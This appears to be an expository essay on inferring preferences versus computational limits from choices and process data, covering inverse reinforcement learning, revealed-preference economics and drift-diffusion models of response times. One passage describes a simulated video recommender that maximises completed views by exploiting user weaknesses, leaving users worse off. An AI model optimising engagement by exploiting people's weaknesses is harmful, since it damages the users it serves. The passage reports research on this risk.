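# Using response times, eye tracking and other process data to tell computational limits from preferences

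## What has to be told apart, and why can choices alone not do it?

A choice depends on what a person wants and on how well they can work out which option will deliver it. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers mostly see only the choice and infer from it what the person wants. This inference is weakest when someone chooses badly, because a bad result can come from an unusual preference or from a failure to work out how to satisfy an ordinary one. Some researchers therefore also record how long people take to choose, where they look, and which pieces of information they open and in what order. Researchers still dispute whether these records can separate the two causes, and the answer differs by kind of error.

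A game from the 2014 world chess championship shows the difficulty. In the sixth game the champion, Magnus Carlsen, moved his king to a square where the challenger, Viswanathan Anand, could give check. Crowther (2014) explains in *World Chess Championship 2014 (6)* that Anand could have captured a pawn with his knight and come out two pawns ahead, with very good winning chances. Anand thought for about a minute, pushed a pawn at the edge of the board instead, and went on to lose.

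Nobody doubts that Anand wanted to win and did not see the capture, but his move alone does not show this. A player who wanted to lose could have pushed the same pawn after the same minute of thought. We can tell because the world title was at stake, Anand noticed the capture as soon as he had moved, and he told the press afterwards that he had been concentrating on his own plan for that pawn.

### Preferences, limits and records of a decision

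A *preference*, or value, is what a person is trying to get. Economists represent it with a utility function and computer scientists with a reward function. Both functions assign numbers to outcomes or actions. A *computational limit* is any limit on a person's ability to work out which option best serves those preferences. For example, people make noisy judgments, stop thinking early, plan only a few steps ahead, attend to only part of what is in front of them, and forget.

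These limits affect behaviour differently. Suppose Anand could face the same position a hundred times with no memory of the earlier occasions. If noise caused the miss, he would sometimes find the capture and sometimes overlook it. If he stopped too early, he would find it by taking five minutes instead of one. If he made a systematic error, such as habitually following his own plan without checking whether the opponent had slipped, he would miss the capture nearly every time, and he might spend any extra time on the same plan. Anand's explanation, that he was not expecting a gift, sounds like a systematic error, though more time might also have helped him.

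Noise is the easiest of these to handle. A common model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(αU), where U is the option's utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With utilities of 1 and 0 and α = 1, the person takes the better option about 73 per cent of the time. An observer who sees enough such choices can infer which option the person prefers, at least if the form of the noise is known. Systematic error does not average out over many choices. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day and regrets it. Under a model that allows only random slips, the daily cigarettes imply that this person values smoking.

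Evans and colleagues also model a more regular inconsistency, in which people discount a reward t days away by the factor 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k = 1 and a person can choose between $70 in seven days and $80 in eight. Today the two are worth 70/8 = 8.75 and 80/9 = 8.89, so the person plans to wait for the $80. On the seventh day, they are worth 70 and 80/2 = 40, so the person takes the $70. More data would confirm the reversal, but an observer would still have to decide which choice expresses what the person wants.

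*Process data* are records of how someone reached a choice. Response time, the time from seeing the options to choosing, is the easiest to collect. Other examples are gaze, recorded by eye trackers, cursor paths, pupil size, and which boxes a person opens when software hides information behind boxes on a screen. The Sochi game also left some process data. According to *Magnus Carlsen Wins Dramatic Game 6 In Sochi World Championship* (2014), a Chess.com report, video shows Carlsen writing the first two characters of his king move, then pausing for six seconds before writing the last. The report interprets the pause as the moment when Carlsen saw his blunder. This is a natural interpretation, but the video shows only that he paused, not why.

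The last term is *identification*. Data of a given kind identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of them, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value. A larger sample therefore does not fix a failure of identification. For example, measuring a rectangle's area, however many times, does not identify its length unless we can assume the rectangle is a square. *Economic Data Engineering* (Caplin, 2021) expresses the same idea as a property of the mapping from models to data, where a class of models is identified if different models always imply different data.

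### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Structural econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning both infer preferences from long sequences of choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a person's observed actions to infer a reward function that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that each assumes people act to maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and that apparent randomness comes from shocks the observer cannot see.

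Even with this premise, expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential" (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). Adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back on leaving does not change the best course of action. This ambiguity is limited, but it becomes much greater when the observer no longer knows how rational the person is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study that case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person moves through a set of states and picks an action in each. The *policy* π lists the action taken in every state. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed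 policy if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Observing more behaviour therefore cannot resolve the ambiguity between preferences and computational limits. Whether their theorem also covers records of the decision process, such as response times, is a separate question.

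A chess example illustrates the theorem. A player faces two positions and has two possible moves in each, a winning move and a quiet one. In position A the winning move is obvious and the player makes it. In position B it is hidden and the player makes the quiet move. The table gives five planner–reward pairs that all produce exactly this behaviour.

| Pair | Rewards in A (winning, quiet) | Rewards in B (winning, quiet) | How the planner picks | The quiet move in B |
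|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Best of the moves noticed; in B the player notices only the quiet one | A mistake |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Returns these two moves whatever the rewards | Neither good nor bad |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest immediate reward | Just what the player wanted |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest immediate reward | A mistake, like the move in A |
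| Sign-flipped | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Worst of the moves noticed; in B the player notices only the quiet one | Right, by luck |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planner-reward pairs degenerate. Each can be built from the policy alone, with no insight into the person. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, which can therefore be set to zero everywhere. The greedy pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else, so every act counts as a perfect success. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward, so every act counts as a failure.

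The sign-flipped pair is more troubling because it keeps all the psychology of the ordinary account. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and whenever (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, (−p, −R) is too. In the example, the player overlooked the winning move in B on both accounts. The ordinary account treats this as a failure to get the win the player wanted, while the flipped account holds that the player wants to avoid winning, won in A by mistake, and avoided winning in B only by missing the move. A helper who trusted the flipped account would steer the player away from the winning move in both positions.

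Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad such help could be by its regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. They borrow a result from work on corrupted reward signals: whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible in that environment. The helper cannot exclude that reward function, because behaviour is consistent with all of them.

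### Why simpler explanations do not win

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the odd pairs can be ruled out as far-fetched by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do when choosing among the many theories that fit the same facts. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program that produces a compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. In the other direction, adding a few lines to a program for the policy produces the indifferent planner with a zero reward, or the greedy pair, whose reward is 1 for what the policy does and 0 otherwise. The complexity of these degenerate pairs is therefore within a small constant of the minimum. The sign-flipped pair needs only two more minus signs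 than the pair it reverses, so simplicity cannot separate a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that the sensible account is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include, for every situation, how far the person's behaviour falls short of what the person wants. They illustrate this with anchoring bias. In a well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to cover how large the shift is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person when the order of questions changes. The policy contains none of this information, so whoever writes the account has to add it.

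Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out the degenerate pairs. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of these pairs run about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is the simplest possible, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy pair. Even if the planner and reward must be about equally complex, one can use the indifferent construction in some states and the greedy one in the others.

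Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. Complexity depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true account of a person is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which is fair but rests on intuition. Their claim that sensible accounts are more complex than degenerate ones is a conjecture supported by examples. The claim that an account and its sign-flipped version are about equally complex requires a much weaker assumption, that negation takes little code in the chosen language, and it would be enough on its own to prevent simplicity from identifying the true account.

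A blog post, *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, argues that this problem matters in practice, unlike most philosophical doubts of its kind, such as Descartes's demon, because errors about human preferences have consequences for AI and appealing to simplicity, the usual way out, does not work here. Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not get from observing behaviour. The practical problem is then to find assumptions that are weak enough to accept and strong enough to be useful.

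### The same problem in economics

Economists reached a similar problem from a different starting point. The classical theory of revealed preference treats a choice of x when y was available as evidence that the person likes x at least as much as y. If the same person later takes y when x is available, the theory has trouble explaining the switch. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, point out that limited search can easily explain it. If people look through the options one at a time, stop at some point, and take the best one they have seen, the person who took y may never have noticed x.

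Limited search can explain any set of final choices, whatever the person's preferences. The person may have examined only the option they chose and then stopped. That option was then the best of those examined, so every utility ranking fits every pattern of choice. Limited search can have the same effect here as the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, although Caplin and Dean's model is an ordinary one that many economists would accept as a description of shopping.

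Final choices alone can never contradict the search model, so Caplin and Dean propose also collecting *choice process data*, a record of the option a person would take at each moment if the decision had to end then. To make people report this honestly, they propose letting subjects change their selection as often as they like and paying them according to the selection in place at a random, unannounced moment. A switch from y to x is evidence of how the person compares the two, because they had already found y when x replaced it. If someone ends with y and never selected x, the record still doesn't show how they compare the two. Caplin and Dean prove that a person's record fits the search model exactly when these switches contain no cycle, such as x replacing y on one occasion and y replacing x on another.

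The theorem itself rests on the assumption that people remember the options they have seen and always hold the best one. Someone who forgot x, or misjudged it at first sight, would produce the same cycle as someone whose tastes had changed.

Caplin and Dean wrote partly in response to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who objected to any use of non-choice data in economics. They argued that economic theories exist to explain choices, so if two theories predict different choices, economists can use choice data to decide between them, and if the theories predict the same choices, economists have no reason to care which is true. Caplin and Dean agree that a measurement is of little use until someone builds a model that connects it to choice, but they defend the new data mainly as an efficient way to narrow down a very large set of possible models. A simpler reply is that two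 theories can predict the same choices but have different implications for whether those choices serve the person well.

Mistaken beliefs are a familiar source of the problem. Caplin defines a mistake as taking an action when an available alternative would have given higher utility. Whether an action is a mistake depends on the person's utility and the true state of the world, but the action also depends on the person's beliefs, which, like utilities, can't be observed directly. In Caplin's example, a student gets every answer wrong on a mathematics test. The answers are consistent with a stable preference for wrong answers, and this is the only interpretation available under classical revealed preference theory, which assumes complete information. Similarly, a buyer who picks a cheap car with a low resale value may have weighed the trade-off well or may have known nothing about resale prices.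 Caplin traces the concern to Henry Block and Jacob Marschak, who called in 1959 for new kinds of observation to separate information from desirability.

Caplin (2025) concludes in *Data Engineering for Cognitive Economics* that standard choice data cannot identify imperfect information or decision-making mistakes, and that researchers have to design new forms of data to do so. These need not be process data. One kind Caplin favours records how choices respond when the underlying facts change. For example, if shoppers buy less when a sales tax is included on the price tag than when the same tax is added at the till, they were probably overlooking the tax at the till.

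### How far modest assumptions go

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, are more optimistic about choices. They accept that behaviour shows nothing about welfare without assumptions, but add that this has always been true, even for perfectly rational people. Suppose someone prefers cake to a painful death whenever they have a choice, but would be happier having death imposed on them than having cake imposed. This person always chooses cake, so no observed choice can refute the hypothesis. Economists dismiss it as absurd, and in doing so they make an assumption. Köszegi and Rabin see no reason to rule out equally mild assumptions that would let choices reveal mistakes.

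The method starts from bets in which a person names a number q between 0 and 1, and a number r is then drawn at random. When r is below q, the person wins $1 with probability 1 − r if a coin lands tails. Otherwise, the person wins $1 with probability r if it lands heads. Someone who believes tails has probability P is indifferent between the two bets when P(1 − r) = (1 − P)r, that is, when r = P. The best answer is therefore q = P, provided the person prefers a higher chance of money and does not otherwise care how the coin lands.

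Suppose the coin is fair, and a person names 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. Either this person enjoys betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails, or the person believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that the other side is "due". Köszegi and Rabin think the second explanation is clearly better, partly because it carries over to other settings. If the same person, after six heads, arranges to receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, the gambler's fallacy lets us infer that the person prefers blueberries. A taste for certain bets would not explain the choice of berries.

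They extend the point to two imaginary investors. Giles values money by its square root and gives heads and tails equal weight. Fiona has the same utility function, but after six heads she gives tails a weight of 0.55. Each then chooses between a gamble that pays $9 on heads and $11 on tails and one that pays $11 on heads and $9.10 on tails. The second gamble pays five cents more on average, and Giles takes it. Fiona takes the first, because her weights give it an expected utility of 0.45√9 + 0.55√11 ≈ 3.17, against 0.45√11 + 0.55√9.10 ≈ 3.15 for the second. An observer who assumes that everyone gives heads and tails equal weight will find Fiona's tastes erratic. Once the observer allows for her mistake, her preferences are as orderly as Giles's and just as easy to measure.

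Köszegi and Rabin's reply is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It still relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, that the person does not care about coin flips for their own sake, since someone with a real taste for betting on change would behave identically. But Köszegi and Rabin show that one sometimes has to assume little. Their method requires an objective standard against which to compare beliefs, such as the known odds of a coin, and money must be worth the same to the person however the event turns out. An investor whose savings are in shares needs money more after a crash, so her bets on the market reflect both her forecasts and her needs.

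Chess comes close to meeting these conditions. Analysis of the position shows which move was best, and it is safe to assume that a challenger for the world title wants to win. There is seldom an agreed best choice of career or dinner.

### Why the difference matters

In Köszegi and Rabin's hardest case, everyone agrees that there was a mistake. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and says that she would choose this now. During labour she asks for them. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice serves her better. Or she may truly want a birth without drugs and have lost self-control, in which case she would have been better off bound to her earlier choice. Both explanations fit the same behaviour but imply opposite advice to a doctor, so judging welfare requires knowing the source of a mistake as well as detecting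 it. Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other predictions on which the two theories differ, as economists do with any rival theories.

The same issue arises on a larger scale in public policy. Small investors who trade often lose a substantial part of their returns to transaction costs. If they enjoy trading, they are paying for a hobby. If they misjudge which shares will do well, a warning could save them tens of thousands of dollars by retirement. Köszegi and Rabin propose testing which explanation is right by having such investors bet on the shares they buy.

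When an AI system learns what people want by watching them, it acts on any misinterpretation of their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a route-recommendation model for Google Maps, estimated from 110 million trips, that infers how travellers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24 per cent, so assuming that drivers are nearly rational can work well in practice. But without some information about what drivers knew, such a model could not distinguish those who like a slow road from those who have never heard of the fast one.

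Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate what happens when a system's objective doesn't require it to tell a user's preferences from their weaknesses. Their recommender picks one video a day from 1,000. Each video has five features that match the user's preferences to some degree and five, such as cliff-hangers, that play on the user's weaknesses. Both kinds of match make the user more likely to watch to the end, but only a match with preferences benefits the user. A recommender that has full information about the user and is designed to maximise completed views gets about 77 per cent of its videos watched to the end. It leaves the user worse off than with no video, at −2.4 on a scale where other activities count as 0. One that picks the video the user would like best gets about 46 per cent watched to the end and leaves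 the user at about +3.

These figures follow from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they illustrate a mechanism but do not estimate its size in any real service. Gorman and Armstrong also see a risk in separating limits from preferences, because a system that learns people's weaknesses can exploit them. They would rather have the system learn values directly than learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour. This advice is hard to follow when behaviour is the only evidence, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that values cannot be inferred from behaviour without some assumption about the planner.

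## How does decision time separate preference strength from caution?

Given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, an observer has to assume something about the planner to infer preferences from choices. For choices between two options, a common assumption is the *drift-diffusion model* (DDM), in which a person collects noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses once the evidence is strong enough. Someone who often picks the worse option may barely prefer the better one, or may be deciding too hastily. The DDM has separate parameters for preference strength and caution, and it predicts how long choices take as well as which option the person picks.

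Psychologists first used the model to study memory and perception in tasks with a correct answer, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Researchers have since applied it to choices between snacks, gambles, delayed payments and ways of sharing money.

### How the model works

Suppose someone is choosing between two snacks. Let W be the running balance of evidence, positive when it favours the snack this person likes better. The balance starts at zero, and after t seconds it is

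W = vt + B,

where B is random noise with mean zero and variance t. The noise follows Brownian motion, the continuous version of a walk whose steps go up or down at random. The *drift rate* v is the average speed at which the evidence moves toward the better snack. The person stops when the balance reaches a *boundary*, and takes the better snack if it reaches b first and the other one if it reaches −b first.

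A high drift rate means the evidence clearly favors one option, so choices are fast and consistent. Raising the boundary makes chance fluctuations less likely to cause a wrong choice but slows each decision, which is why researchers interpret the boundary as caution.

Most applications add two more parameters. *Non-decision time* is the time a person needs to take in the options and press a key, and is included in every response time. A *starting-point bias* gives one option a head start, so the balance begins away from zero.

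In studies of preference, researchers usually set the drift rate equal to the difference between the two options' utilities. More exactly, drift is this difference times a processing efficiency that can vary with the person and the problem, so it measures strength of preference only where efficiency stays the same. The utilities are those the person perceives, so if someone systematically misjudges an option, the misjudgment becomes part of the drift. The "better" option in the formulas below is therefore the one that seems better to that person. The DDM can separate noise and early stopping from preference, but it does not detect systematic error.

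### What choices leave open

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, give the two formulas that matter here, for a person with no head start:

- probability of choosing the better option = 1/(1 + e^(−2bv))
- mean decision time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

The function tanh(bv) is simply the probability of choosing the better option minus the probability of choosing the worse one.

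Drift and boundary enter the first formula only as the product bv, so an observer can't estimate them separately from choices alone, however many are recorded. The formula has the same form as the e^(αU) rule from the previous section, with α times the utility difference equal to 2bv. A low α could therefore mean that the person sees little difference between the options or that they stop early.

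Mean decision time supplies the missing piece. Count each choice of the better option as +1 and each choice of the other as −1. When the person stops, the balance of evidence is at b or −b, so on average it equals b times the mean signed choice. The balance also moves at an average speed of v, so on average it must equal v times the mean decision time. Setting the two equal gives

mean signed choice / mean decision time = v/b.

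Choices give bv and this ratio gives v/b. Multiplying them gives v², and dividing the first by the second gives b².

Person A has a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 1, while person B has a drift rate of 0.25 and a boundary of 2. The product of drift rate and boundary is 0.5 for both, so each chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time, and we couldn't tell them apart from their choices alone. But A takes 0.92 seconds on average and B takes 3.70. The mean signed choice is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 for both, so the ratio of mean signed choice to mean time is 0.46/0.92 = 0.5 for A and 0.46/3.70 = 0.125 for B. Multiplying the product by this ratio gives the squared drift rate, v². For A, v² = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the drift rate is 0.5. For B, v² = 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, so the drift rate is 0.25.

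The table shows what would happen if each adopted the other's boundary.

| Person | Drift rate | Boundary | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |
| A with B's boundary | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| B with A's boundary | 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |

A could avoid more than half of the wrong choices by slowing down. B is already slow and makes mistakes mainly because the evidence is weak. If both process information equally efficiently, B's mistakes also matter less, because B sees only half as much difference between the options as A does.

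A's low boundary may be reasonable, because the best boundary depends on how much a person values the time spent deciding. Someone who would rather use that time for something other than comparing snacks may be right to stop early. The model measures how much evidence a person requires before choosing, but not whether that amount is too little.

### Two ways to be misled

Both calculations require the time spent deciding, but a computer records the time until a key press. Suppose A and B each need an extra 0.4 seconds to read the screen and respond, and the observer ignores this. A's mean time becomes 1.32 seconds, and the formulas give a drift rate of about 0.42 and a boundary of about 1.20, so A's preference looks weaker than it is and A looks more cautious than A is. B's estimates hardly change, because 0.4 seconds is a small part of B's total.

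A head start in the evidence for one option can look like a preference for it. If a third person, C, has a boundary of 1 and a drift rate of zero, C prefers neither snack. But if C's evidence starts at 0.46 in favour of the snack on the left, C chooses that snack 73 per cent of the time and takes 0.79 seconds on average, which is close to A's record. An observer can tell A and C apart by sorting their decision times by choice. In the basic model, decision times do not depend on which option wins, so A averages 0.92 seconds either way. C averages 0.62 seconds when choosing the left snack and 1.24 seconds when choosing the other, because the evidence starts further from the other snack's boundary.

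If the head start varies from trial to trial and averages zero, it does not change the ratio. The average balance at the end is still v times the mean time, so the mean signed choice divided by the mean time is still v/b. Echenique and colleagues prove this and note that it is useful in practice because standard maximum-likelihood estimation becomes intractable in this case, even for simple distributions of the head start.

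### Preferences from times alone

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, asked whether the link between time and preference is strong enough to use. In their example, Anne and Bob each choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today, but Anne takes five seconds and Bob takes ten. Konovalov and Krajbich infer that Anne is probably more patient, because she seems to have found the delayed payment more attractive. As A and B show, Bob might instead have a higher boundary. Konovalov and Krajbich accept that differences in strategy or ability could mislead an observer, and they treat whether the link is still strong enough to use as an empirical question.

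In one of their experiments, 61 people first chose whether to take the same gamble, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Taking it makes sense for anyone who weighs losses less than 1.6 times as heavily as gains. Forty-four refused, and this choice alone can't show which of them were more averse to losses. But those who refused faster tended to be more loss averse, as measured from all 30 of their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Among the 17 who took the gamble, the correlation was about as large, but with so few people it could be due to chance.

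They also tried to recover preferences without looking at choices. A single response time shows roughly how far a person is from indifference, but not which option they prefer. A second question can reveal that. Suppose Anne and Bob both take five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. When the later payment rises to $50, Bob takes four seconds and Anne takes six. The increase made the choice easier for Bob and harder for Anne, so Bob was already leaning toward waiting and Anne toward taking the money now.

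Konovalov and Krajbich applied this idea to three sets of data: 39 people choosing whether to gamble, 41 choosing between immediate and delayed payments, and 30 dividing money between themselves and a stranger. They estimated each person's preferences from response times in three ways and compared the results with estimates from the same person's choices. Two of the methods fit a DDM, one with the same boundary for everyone and the other with a separate boundary for each person. For the third, they took the slowest tenth of a person's decisions, calculated the preference that would make the person indifferent in each, and averaged the results. For example, someone who values money delayed by t days at 1/(1 + kt) of its amount, with k = 0.02, is indifferent between $25 today and $40 in 30 days, so a very slow choice between them suggests a k near 0.02.

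| Preference | DDM, one boundary for all | DDM, a boundary for each person | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to losses | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discounting of delayed money | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The figures are correlations with the choice-based estimates. Using a common boundary assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which is the point in dispute. Fitting a separate boundary for each person raised the correlation for three of the four preferences, as one would expect if people differ in caution. But these fits failed for some people, including 16 of the 39 in the data on delayed payments, and the second column excludes them.

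The crude third method did better than the common-boundary DDM throughout. It compares each person's decisions only with that person's other decisions, so someone who is slow about everything doesn't distort the estimates. It also relies on very slow choices, which are the most informative because they seldom happen far from indifference, while quick choices can happen at any strength of preference.

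These results show that response times carry much of the same information about preferences as choices do, but not that response times can correct choices, because the choice-based estimates were the standard of comparison.

### Predicting new choices

A more demanding test is whether response times improve predictions of choices that were not used to fit the model. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared the DDM with logistic regression, which is the usual method for choices between two options and ignores response times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reuses data from one of the study's experiments and describes that experiment's design. In the first part, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack. In the second, they chose between pairs of snacks, once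 per pair. Clithero estimated the model from the first part and used it to predict choices in the second.

The DDM predicted choices better than logistic regression in both of Clithero's experiments, and it also predicted response times. An earlier conference abstract, *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, reports that the gain was substantial for snacks whose values differed by a moderate amount and small for snacks with very similar or very different values. This makes sense because a choice between nearly equal snacks is close to a coin toss, which no method can predict well, while any method can predict the choice when the values are far apart.

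The same data show that choices alone can't always reveal which of two options someone prefers. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a reanalysis of Clithero's experiment, tabulates 31 people's answers for a pair of snacks. Of these people, 26 gave the same answer all ten times for both snacks. Eleven of those 26 always chose both snacks over the reference or always chose the reference over both, so we can't tell from their choices which snack they like more. If someone always chooses both snacks over the reference but answers faster for one, the DDM implies that they like that one more.

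Of the other 15, nine always said yes to the first snack and no to the second, and six always did the reverse. An analyst who pooled their answers would see a fairly even split and could mistake these firm but opposite tastes for noise or weak preference. Analysts should therefore estimate drift and boundary separately for each person where the data allow.

Neither experiment had an independent measure of what the snacks were worth to people. *Measuring Utility with Diffusion Models*, by Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, used tasks in which the stakes were known. In one, people first learned that six Japanese characters paid a fixed reward with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, and then chose from every pair eight times. The researchers calculated utilities from choice frequencies and mean times, without using the true probabilities. The utilities rose in a nearly straight line with those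 probabilities, as they should if people had learned the odds and wanted the reward. In this setting, at least, differences in drift tracked differences in value.

They also found that people chose faster than the DDM predicted when both options were good. An observer who relied on the model for such a pair could overestimate the strength of the preference or underestimate the person's caution.

### Patience and delayed payments

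Echenique and colleagues base a general estimation method on the ratio v/b. If z is the signed choice and t the response time, the average of tx²/2 − zx over many decisions is smallest when x equals the mean of z divided by the mean of t. Researchers can therefore write x as a function of the options' features, such as money and delay, and find the weights that minimize this average. They don't need a formula for the whole distribution of response times. The method yields the weights divided by b, which is enough to predict choices. Logistic regression on the choices yields the weights multiplied by b, so combining the two estimates gives the weights and the boundary separately.

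Echenique and colleagues applied the method to data that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019, in which 100 people each chose about 140 times between an amount of money now and ten dollars later. They estimated a separate model for each person from the first 100 choices and used it to predict the remaining 40 or so. The DDM mispredicted 6.3 per cent of these choices when estimated with response times and 7.5 per cent when estimated from choices alone. A race model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen, mispredicted 12.2 per cent even with response times.

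Response times therefore helped, but only by about half a choice out of 40 per person. Choosing the right model mattered more than adding the times. Echenique and colleagues also report that 95 per cent of response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. This is weaker support than it seems, because only about 83 per cent would do so in an exact DDM with a drift rate of zero. The predicted times were therefore probably more spread out than the real ones.

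Including response times also changed the estimates of patience. Echenique and colleagues calculate a discount factor, e^(−w/m), from a person's weights on money (m) and delay (w). A higher factor means that the person is more patient, because delayed money keeps more of its value, although the paper states the reverse at one point. For almost 90 per cent of people, the factor was higher when the model used response times. The researchers conclude that the standard method, which uses only choices, slightly underestimates discount factors. They consider the new estimates more credible because the model with response times predicts better.

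Separating preference from caution cannot explain this shift, because the discount factor depends only on the ratio of the two weights, and multiplying or dividing both by b leaves that ratio unchanged. If a DDM had generated the data, the two methods would agree about every person's patience given unlimited data. When they differ in the same direction for almost everyone, either 100 choices are too few for one of the methods to be accurate, or the model describes the choices or the times wrongly. The estimates that use response times predict slightly better, which is some reason to prefer them.

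### Does the model fit?

The formulas for A and B calculate two parameters, a drift rate and a boundary, from two numbers, an accuracy and a mean time. They give a result for almost any pair of numbers, even when the person decides in an entirely different way. Fudenberg, Strack and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, warn that the model will therefore pass a test based only on these averages even when it is false.

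There are signs that the simplest version is false. With a fixed drift rate and boundary and no head start for either option, slow decisions should be right as often as fast ones. Konovalov and Krajbich found that people were less consistent when they were slow, even after allowing for how close the options were. When people faced the same gambles twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, against 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. This may be because the drift rate varies from one occasion to the next, because people start out leaning toward the kind of option they usually prefer, or because the boundary falls, so that people settle for weaker evidence the longer they deliberate.

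Fudenberg and colleagues allow the boundary to change over time in any way, and work out what the data must then look like. Let p(t) be the share of choices made at time t that go to the more popular option. The drift rate follows from the average imbalance of choices and the mean time:

v = √(I/2T),

where T is the mean decision time and I is the average, over all decisions, of p·ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/p). The boundary at time t is then ln(p/(1 − p)) divided by 2v. For A, p is 0.73 at every moment and the log-odds are 1, so I is 0.46, v is √(0.46/1.85) = 0.5, and the boundary is 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 throughout. If the share fell to 60 per cent among slower decisions, the estimated boundary would fall with it.

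They prove that no other drift rate and boundary could have produced the data, provided the drift rate is not zero. This is identification in the strict sense, with noise fixed at one unit and non-decision time either absent or constant. The result also makes the model testable. If the whole distribution of decision times simulated with the estimated drift rate and boundary does not match the observed one, no DDM of this kind is right.

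Choices among several options allow two further checks. The boundary should be the same for every pair of snacks, because it is a property of the person. If drift is a difference in utility, the drift rate for x over z must equal the rate for x over y plus the rate for y over z.

Non-decision time remains a problem. Fudenberg and colleagues conjecture that if it varies randomly from trial to trial, its distribution cannot be separated from the boundary without restricting the boundary's shape. Slow reading and growing impatience could then produce the same data.

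### Do the parameters mean what their names suggest?

A model can fit the data well even if its "boundary" measures something other than caution. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) tested this by changing how people decided and asking experts to work out what had changed. Twenty psychology students judged whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. The experimenters varied difficulty by making 10 or 20 per cent of the dots move together. They varied caution by telling students to be either accurate or fast, and when speed was the goal, they warned anyone who took more than 0.8 seconds. They varied bias by making one direction twice as common as the other.

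Dutilh and colleagues built 14 data sets from these trials, each comparing two conditions that differed in one, two, three or none of these respects. Seventeen teams then judged whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time differed between the conditions, and in which direction, without knowing what the experimenters had done. No two teams used the same procedure. On average they got 71 per cent of the answers right, whereas a team that always answered "no difference" would have got 52 per cent. Teams using the simple DDM averaged 74 per cent, and those using more elaborate versions averaged 73. Two teams that used no formal model and relied on summary statistics and experience also averaged 74.

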